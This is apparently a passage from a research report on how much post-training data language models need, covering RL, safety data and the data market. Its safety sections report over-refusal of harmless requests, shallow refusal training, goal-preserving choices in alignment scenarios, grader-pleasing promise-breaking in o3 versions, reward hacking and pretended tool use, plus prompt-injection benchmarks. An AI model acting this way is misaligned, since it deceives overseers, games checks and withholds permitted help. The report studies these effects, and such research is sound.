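Stronger evidence that post-training adds abilities comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control everything the model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model separate functions that transform strings of characters, but no combinations of them. With reinforcement learning, the model learned to apply one function to the result of another, and this skill carried over to new settings. The researchers regard combining old skills as a way to acquire new ones.

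In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, a task in which they could check every step of the model's work. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

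The trained model learned to combine rules into shortcuts it had never seen in pretraining. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps and became more common than single rules at about 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

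Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first and then stalled. An attempt can succeed despite an invalid step, and fine-tuning trains the model to repeat that step too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in the failures.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The length limit made the hardest string problems impossible, so the pretrained model might have solved some of them with more room to write. The model gained a faster procedure built from rules it already had. A supporter of the origin claim could accept this as a rearrangement of old knowledge, but training did more than select among solutions the model already produced.

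A model that has learned separate skills won't necessarily learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed when a problem required two at once. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this more directly with chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the earlier SFT data had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The researchers note that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

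Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that fits both results. What reinforcement learning can do depends on whether the starting model can carry out each separate skill and whether it ever produces a complete solution in the number of attempts that training allows. If it does both, training makes complete solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never completes a solution, training can teach it to combine them only after it happens to succeed. If it lacks a skill, it needs demonstrations or more midtraining first.

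In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some versions could perform every separate step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never completed a solution and so were never rewarded. Training on a modest number of demonstrations of the combined task fixed this. The tasks were artificial, but the same lack of reward leads developers to drop problems a model always fails.

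In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied much the same idea to real mathematics problems. They had the model make up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then chose ten problems that it solved only rarely and ten that were just too hard for it, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

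Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. A few dozen well-chosen problems with worked solutions were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to exceed the starting models' limit. This result supports the use of small, carefully selected datasets, but it is also evidence against the strict form of the origin claim, because a teacher supplied the missing solutions during post-training.

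A long enough reinforcement learning run may also expand the range of problems a model can solve, without a teacher. The best-known claim of this comes from ProRL, a 2025 recipe that combines more training steps with varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, its developers argue that prolonged training makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. Qu also cites work from 2026 in which reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints improved results both on a single attempt and across many attempts, while the usual sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues and Oh and colleagues observed may therefore come from current recipes rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

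### Why large-scale training can pay even if the abilities are old

Even if every ability came from pretraining, a developer could still gain a great deal from more post-training. Most users ask for one answer and have no way to pick out a correct one from 256. Someone who could recognize a correct answer would still need an average of 100 attempts from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, and would pay for those attempts on every new problem, while the developer pays for training once.

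Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in about 36% of cases. At 99% per step, it does so in about 82%. The base model may well have been able to perform every step, but few people would pay for an agent that finishes about a third of its tasks.

The results that support the origin claim also show how much room for improvement remains. After 450 training steps, the model trained by Yue and colleagues solved 28.3% of the Omni-MATH problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 69.1% when allowed 256 attempts at each problem. Even if the base model's score is a hard limit on what training can achieve, the trained model was more than 40 points below it. All six reinforcement learning algorithms that the researchers compared left a gap of this size.

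Finding a small adaptation can also take a lot of computation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. There are more than 10¹³⁰⁰ possible programs of 4,358 bits, and the researchers needed training data and many trial runs to find a good one. Reinforcement learning is a similar search, so it may take millions of attempts even when the result is simple enough to teach with a thousand examples.

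The case for post-training is weaker when a computer can check the answers and one success is enough. A scientist looking for a proof or a better design, for example, has little use for a model that repeats the same wrong answer. For such work, Oh and colleagues suggest running a large base model many times instead of its post-trained version. On WebShop, the largest Gemma base model overtook its post-trained counterpart after about three attempts.

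## Safety behaviour under small and large amounts of training

Reliability matters even more for safety than for mathematics, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until the model gives one. Developers therefore have to check a model's worst responses as well as its average ones. They also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model could avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

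### LIMA's 13 safety examples

LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, for which Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that refused all or part of the request and explained why. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 24 of its answers (80%) safe. It gave safe answers to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address but was more likely to answer unsafely when the user's bad intent was only implied.

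A thousand demonstrations, which may have been enough to make LIMA helpful, did not make it safe. It failed on 40% of the malicious prompts, compared with 12% of the general prompts that the researchers graded. If each attempt had a 60% chance of a safe answer and the attempts were independent, a user who tried three wordings would have a 78% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. But the test included only ten malicious prompts, so the true rate of safe answers to such requests could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The researchers also didn't test a version trained without the 13 safety examples, so it is unknown how much of the safe behavior came from them.

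### Llama 2's 100,000 safety samples

Meta tested the effect of the amount of safety data more directly while developing Llama 2-Chat. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed, varied how many of about 100,000 safety samples it added, from none to all, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on each mixture for two passes. One test prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. Meta's reward models scored most of the responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

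| Safety samples (approximate) | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insulting jokes | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1,000 | Insulting jokes and a short warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | Insulting jokes and a short warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25,000 | Refusal, then some milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50,000 | Refusal and advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | Refusal and advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

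As Meta added more safety data, the average safety score on its safety test set rose substantially, and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data. The safety results count against the claim that a small amount of data is enough for safety, because a thousand samples left many bad responses that a hundred thousand removed. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward model, and Meta didn't test whether choosing the thousand samples more carefully would have given better results.

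The extra data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Refusals of ordinary prompts remained very rare, rising from one (0.006%) to eight (0.05%). On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas crack", the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. The roast jokes are a borderline case too, since people at a roast expect to be insulted. Another user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model trained on all the safety data declined and explained the importance of respectful language.

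Meta found that its model learned a lot from a small number of safety demonstrations. After collecting a few thousand, the company switched entirely to RLHF for safety, partly because the model's safe responses were often more detailed than those an average annotator would write. It also had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful responses, and used the results for further training. Over several rounds, the number of successful attacks per person per hour on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Finding rare failures takes many attempts, so much of the work in safety training is discovering which examples the model needs.

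### Safety training that affects only the first few tokens

A model can learn to refuse without becoming robustly safe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest follows from that. If the response begins differently, the model may continue much as its base model would have. Lin and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 models is consistent with this: the chat model and its base model differed less often as an answer went on.

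This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but for safety it describes a weakness. A model with shallow safety training can refuse plainly worded harmful requests in a test and still fail against less obvious attacks. Good test results after training on a small safety set are therefore weak evidence of robustness. More data of the same kind might not help much either, because each added refusal teaches the model the same opening words. Qi and colleagues propose adding training responses that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, so that the model learns to recover later in a response.

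### Safety data before post-training

Pretraining can also affect how much safety training a model needs. Meta noticed that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining text about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For two of the models, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data.

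They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the scenarios drawn from articles, but not about those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
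|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, including about 176,000 safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. So the post-training did not make up for the difference in earlier training.

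The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. The earlier data, at about 5.5 billion tokens, was also larger than the SFT stage, which used about 4 billion over two passes. But the researchers got most of the benefit from 500 million tokens added in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, the model given this late addition made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

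Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the method on a stronger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Between pretraining and post-training, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). A second copy got the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third got none. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

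On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on AI documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the copy trained on the other AI documents. In agent tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of AI document might make misalignment more prominent for the model.

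This is good evidence that the effect in the multiple-choice tests doesn't automatically carry over to real work. It doesn't show that alignment midtraining fails in general, because OpenAI tried only one kind of document and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### A small safety set found by automated researchers

The best recent case for small safety datasets comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that propose a way to improve a model's behavior, train the model, check the results and try again. In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could create training data but not change the training method, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours.

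The best solution used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. It raised the early model's score to 65% on an automated audit covering ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues note that published recipes use hundreds of times as much data, including about 300,000 preference pairs for Tulu 3 and over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

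This comparison overstates how sufficient the small set was. The early version of Opus had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, while the Tulu 3 and Llama 2 data also had to teach general helpfulness. The agent used the audit to choose among its solutions, so the winning score partly reflects picking the best of many noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 2,400 examples were easy to write, but finding them took dozens of rounds of training and testing.

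In their main experiments, the researchers had agents work on one type of failure at a time in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. A typical training set had about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, methods with more data scored no better than those with less. This fits the quantity claim, but the methods differed in many other ways, and nobody tested the same method with more data. Power seeking was an exception, since the best tenth of methods used 530 examples on average and the worst tenth used 286.

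The results depended on the training method. For sycophancy, agents limited to SFT closed at most 6% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Adding a loss that trained the model toward output probabilities from a version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and agents free to use any method reached 26.4%. A small dataset can therefore look insufficient because the developer is using the wrong training method.

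The agents also ran into over-refusal, the problem Meta had seen with Llama 2. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored only 21.6. Optimizing for one benchmark also risked poor results on others. One method closed 71% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark it was built for, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

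### Side effects of large data mixtures

Large post-training sets usually combine many smaller ones, and patterns in any of them can affect the model in ways the developer didn't intend. In an example from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It had presumably learned to correct false statements and was reacting to the form of the question.

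To find what causes such behavior, the researchers studied Tulu 3, whose developers had released all of its roughly 940,000 SFT examples. They used a language model to describe the features of each prompt and response, then looked for prompt features that often appeared with the unwanted behavior.

| Pattern in the training data | Unintended behavior |
|---|---|
| About 250 prompts ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, and the responses correct them | The model denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
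| 220 examples teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI made it | It sometimes says the institute made other companies' models |
| "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one programming dataset | It writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language |
| Many mathematics prompts with LaTeX formatting have responses that use a software tool | It pretends to use the tool, which it doesn't have, and makes more errors |

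Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause of the first pattern by training models on different versions of the data. Removing the corrections of false claims, or adding examples that accepted true ones, made the model less likely to reject true claims, while it still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not stop the model from pretending to use tools, so later training doesn't necessarily repair a fault from SFT.

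These results support part of the less-is-more thesis, since 220 or 250 examples in a set of nearly a million were enough to change behavior. They also show an advantage of a dataset small enough for a developer to read in full. But a small dataset can have the same kind of fault. If all 13 of LIMA's safety prompts had sounded rude, for example, the model could have learned to refuse rude requests instead of harmful ones. One of the successful repairs was to add examples that showed the model when not to use a behavior.

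The researchers also searched for unwarranted refusals in commercial models. For four of the six they tested, all 75 prompts the search produced led to one. The search was designed to find failures, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. The researchers studied only single exchanges and mostly traced behavior to SFT data, so they couldn't say how full reinforcement learning would change the results.

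### Reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

A different risk of long reinforcement learning is that a model may learn to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward, even if its user or developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

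The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers repeated this with versions from earlier and later in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

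| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would score well. It kept its promise most of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it had not simply become more dishonest.

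For a broader test, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the difference between two copies as a gap in log-odds:

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the alternative. R₂ is how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the earlier version's promise-breaking rates and 4.2 for the later version's. The average gap between the grader and other parties across 14 coding tests also grew during training. The gap changed much less when the researchers compared users with OpenAI's leadership instead.

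All of this comes from intermediate versions of one model, tested on programming tasks, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. The model didn't always recall the implanted beliefs, and the researchers can't rule out that some documents were more persuasive than others. The finding still makes OpenAI's midtraining experiment harder to interpret. Scores on most of the chat tests in that experiment improved during reinforcement learning, but a reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test because it recognizes what the test rewards.

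Theoretical work suggests that the variety of training matters as well as its length. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 attempts, spread evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practised in about 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only about ten if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, is useful in every environment, so the model can practise it in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of compute.

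A trait can also spread without being useful. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that never affected the reward became more common when it tended to occur in high-scoring responses and less common when it tended to occur in low-scoring ones. A trait that appeared in no responses could not spread. Developers therefore have reason to care about a model's behavior before reinforcement learning begins, even if midtraining on stories about AI turns out to be a poor way to improve it. Geodesic, the group that ran the alignment pretraining experiments, uses another simplified model in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* to explore how such starting conditions affect the outcome.

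If the prediction about variety is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training also makes a model useful for many kinds of work. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, since they followed a single run in which the model was also becoming more capable. To test it, researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, some in a few environments and others in many, and then measure how strongly each copy sides with its grader.

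## Why developers kept collecting more data

Long post-training is expensive and can make a model overcautious or teach it to please its grader, but developers have kept doing more of it. Some have explained why, and outsiders have suggested less flattering motives. Several of the explanations concern kinds of data and work that Zhou and colleagues left out of the LIMA experiments, so a developer could accept much of the less-is-more thesis and still have reason to buy a million preference comparisons.

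### Judging answers instead of writing them

The Llama 2 paper gives the fullest explanation from a developer, in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision". Touvron and colleagues write that many of them preferred demonstrations at first, because a written answer gives the model a denser signal than a choice between two answers, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds when reinforcement learning proved very effective for the time and money it took.

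Touvron and colleagues see two weaknesses in demonstrations. Annotators write with varying care, and a model that imitates all of them also learns from the worst answers. Imitation also limits the model to the writing ability of the most skilled annotators. With comparisons, people can reject careless answers and recognize answers better than any they could have written. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, which people can appreciate and criticize without being artists.

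Meta's researchers checked 180 examples and often found the fine-tuned Llama 2's answers as good as the human-written ones. This suggested that the model was already close to its annotators' level. If that was true in general, more demonstrations from the same people would have taught it little. But Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model's answers were as good, or whether the researchers knew which answers the model had written. Matching the annotators Meta had hired is also easier than matching the best writers it could have found.

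A model trained by imitation isn't strictly limited by the quality of its examples, either. Suppose five annotators each answer a factual question correctly 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Their most common answer is right at least 84% of the time, so a model that learns from all five and gives that answer can be more accurate than any one of them. The s1 model improved a great deal even though nearly half of its training solutions were wrong.

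Judging also has limits, because an annotator who can't solve a problem may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature on the people who produce training data, reports that more than a year earlier, people in the industry worried that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Developers now pay lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates to assess answers, which raises the limit on both judging and writing.

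Meta's argument about demonstrations is consistent with LIMA. Zhou and colleagues also tried to keep out careless answers, by choosing high-scoring forum answers, and Meta stopped paying for new demonstrations after 27,540. The argument justifies collecting comparisons, which LIMA didn't use, but it doesn't show that Meta needed 1.4 million of them.

### Fresh comparisons for a changing model

Meta's reason for continuing to buy comparisons was that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the chat model starts to write different kinds of responses. A simple calculation shows why an old reward model becomes less useful. Suppose its score for a response is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a bell curve. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several responses, the share of its apparent advantage that comes from error is, on average,

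σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q is the spread in quality among the responses and σ_E is the spread of the errors. If the spreads are equal, half of the advantage is error. If a better chat model's responses vary only half as much in quality while the errors stay the same size, the share rises to 1 / (0.25 + 1), or 80%. The reward model has become no less accurate about any single response, but choosing by its score now achieves much less.

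Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it trains the chat model to produce whatever responses the reward model overrates. Annotators can rank those responses lower in new comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues cite earlier research for the loss of accuracy. They don't publish a test of an old reward model on newer responses, but they do give some indirect evidence. SteamSHP, a public reward model developed alongside a Stanford set of forum comparisons, predicted 75.7% of the choices in that set but only 52.8% of those in Meta's helpfulness test, where guessing would score 50%. Part of the drop comes from the many near-ties in Meta's test, but they can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 scored 58.6% on the same test without specific training for the task.

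Drift may call for newer comparisons without calling for more of them. Ten thousand new pairs in each round might have been enough, but Meta didn't test smaller batches. DeepSeek limited the damage in another way, by using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. LIMA doesn't show how many new comparisons are needed, because Zhou and colleagues trained no reward model and tuned their model only once, so they never had to update their thousand examples as the model changed.

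### More kinds of work than LIMA tested

Most of LIMA's test prompts were single requests for things like advice, explanations or a piece of writing. Companies also want models that write software, use tools, read long documents and work in many languages. Meta prepared separate data for each of these abilities when it trained Llama 3.

The list has since grown to include ordinary office work. For an Epoch AI newsletter published around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that train models or build reinforcement learning environments. The interviewees saw strong growth in tasks such as updating customer records, filing expense reports and making slides. In one kind of task, the model builds a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy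 to produce but that training on them does less to improve other abilities.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* goes further and argues that models learn what developers train them on and show "no notable signs of generalization". It attributes their success at programming to an unusually rich public record, including 28 million repositories and the discussions around them. It argues that progress in science is harder because researchers rarely publish their failed experiments or the reasoning that led to a result. However, developers use much of the public code in pretraining, so the programming example fits quite well with the claim that models' abilities originate there.

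The claim about generalization is too strong, because a model doesn't need examples of every skill. Llama 2's post-training data had no annotations of tool use, yet Touvron and colleagues show an example in which the model worked out what several tools were for and called them in sequence. With a calculator, it also scored between 67% and 82% on three sets of arithmetic word problems. Toolformer, which was trained specifically to use tools, scored between 29% and 44%, but it was built on a much smaller and older model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of tool-use data.

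More post-training data may not fix every weakness. Llama 2-Chat's performance was fragile in languages other than English, which Touvron and colleagues attributed to the small amount of non-English text in pretraining.

Breadth also explains only part of the total. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its conversations. If a product had to handle 500 kinds of work and each needed 30 examples, the developer would need 15,000 demonstrations. That is about half the number Meta bought for Llama 2, and far fewer than the millions that developers generated later. Adding data to cover more kinds of work is consistent with the quantity claim, which makes an exception for data that add diversity. It conflicts with the sufficiency claim only if "enough" means enough for a whole product, which LIMA never tested.

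### Finding rare failures

A model that gives a good answer most of the time can still be a poor product. If a service handles ten million requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 bad answers a day, and a 0.1% rate means 10,000. Users would notice the difference, but a test like LIMA's, with 300 prompts, could easily fail to reveal it. On that many prompts, a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance of showing no failures, and a model with a 1% rate would show only three on average.

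Rare failures are also expensive to find, because annotators have to read about 30,000 responses to collect 30 examples of a failure that occurs once in a thousand. This could explain why a developer that accepts LIMA's claim about how much a model can learn from 30 examples still ends up with a million comparisons, most of which would record little or nothing wrong.

Meta's evidence for the benefit is suggestive. Touvron and colleagues show that the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. They also gave the model ten factual and ten creative prompts and sampled 25 responses to each, varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. After RLHF, the model's answers to a factual question stayed much the same even at high temperatures, while its poems and stories remained varied.

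However, a model can become consistently wrong. Large data mixtures also introduce rare failures. For example, researchers traced some odd behaviors to Tulu 3's data. Developers therefore can't assume that more data of any kind will make a model more reliable.

This explanation conflicts with the sufficiency claim if a sufficient dataset has to make a model dependable. Zhou and colleagues didn't claim that their dataset did this, since they conceded that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product. The explanation doesn't conflict with the origin claim, because a model can have an ability and use it unreliably.

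### Cheap attempts and expensive tasks

Generating examples with a model takes far less human work than writing them by hand, but the results can be repetitive or wrong. When asked for stories about historic events without further guidance, Claude wrote three out of four about the Lighthouse of Alexandria, according to *The Jagged AI Frontier*. The essay recommends basing each request on a source document, such as a Wikipedia article, and checking the output where possible. To check a bug fix, a developer can run the project's existing tests and have a model write new ones, which are usually easier to write than the fix itself.

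With a good checker, each further attempt takes only computation, so even a small benefit per example can justify generating millions. A person who spends an hour on each example soon has reason to stop. The checker reduces the work needed for each example, which doesn't contradict the quantity claim as long as the checks keep the quality up. LIMA contained no data of this kind.

Checking doesn't remove the human work, though. Somebody has to create the tasks, and Barber and Denain found that good ones are expensive.

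| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| A very complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website for agents to practice on | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate from Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in persuading customers that cheap tasks cost more in the end. If the estimate is roughly right, paying more for better tasks can save money. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 per task and 20% of the tasks turn out to be useless. With $2,400 of computation per task, each useful task costs $3,400 / 0.8, or $4,250. If the developer pays $1,500 for more careful work and only 5% are useless, each useful task costs $3,900 / 0.95, or about $4,105.

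Faulty graders are common enough for this to matter. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models that earn a reward without doing the task, for example by looking up later versions of a code repository that contain the solution. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry, reports that OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had substantial faults. The benchmark's makers had already tried to remove bad problems, and a company buying thousands of new tasks in a hurry will probably do worse.

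Many kinds of work, such as financial analysis and advertising, have no automatic test of quality, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria that a model can use to judge answers. 凤凰网 describes a project in which several hundred people wrote realistic user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a full list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. As with LIMA, part of this work is writing careful demonstrations by hand.

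### What developers pay for expert data

Many of the published figures on this market are about Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that hires professionals to produce training data and assess models. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

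*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June and that about two-thirds of it goes to the contractors. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

The whole market probably grew more slowly than Mercor did. Scale AI, an older rival, already had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and some of Scale's other customers reportedly left. Some of Mercor's new revenue may therefore have come from existing budgets.

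Figures for environments alone are scarcer. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed, but not necessarily committed to, spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to five million tasks, or fewer if it also had to pay for the environments themselves. Chinese developers also buy from American companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a November 2026 Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, with no separate figure for environments.

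These sums are large for data but small compared with computing costs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. That total presumably includes running models for customers, but a developer with so much hardware still has good reason to pay for useful tasks rather than train on worthless ones.

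The spending is evidence that buyers think it is worth having more than a thousand examples. It is weaker evidence that they want sheer quantity, because they are paying for scarce expertise, new kinds of work and careful review.

### Leaderboards, rivals and sellers

Developers might also collect data to raise benchmark scores rather than to make their models more useful. They often run benchmarks to find a model's weaknesses, then generate data to fix those weaknesses. *The Jagged AI Frontier* warns that this can fit a model to a benchmark's format and type of question, so that it scores well but disappoints users. 硅星人 reports, without naming its sources, that some companies buy questions specifically to climb leaderboards. The size of a dataset bought for that purpose would not show how much data a good assistant needs. But *The Jagged AI Frontier* also suggests that big developers probably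 have private tests based on real users' requests, which would expose a model that was good only at public benchmarks.

Developers may also have collected more data to imitate their competitors. When ChatGPT appeared, other groups quickly collected its conversations and trained on them, and the same happened with reasoning models even though their developers tried to hide the reasoning. For a company that is behind, copying a stronger model's answers is much easier than running reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that such companies prefer SFT partly because "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". Some demonstration sets may therefore be very large because the examples were easy to get. Investors imitate each other too. According to 硅星人, the Chinese boom in data companies followed the American one by about half a year, and UniPat, a Chinese firm less than a year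 old, was reportedly discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion.

Imitation better explains why followers kept collecting more data than why leaders did. A company with the strongest model has no better rival to copy and still has to find out which tasks and graders work. Copying a rival's method can also be sensible when the rival's results are good.

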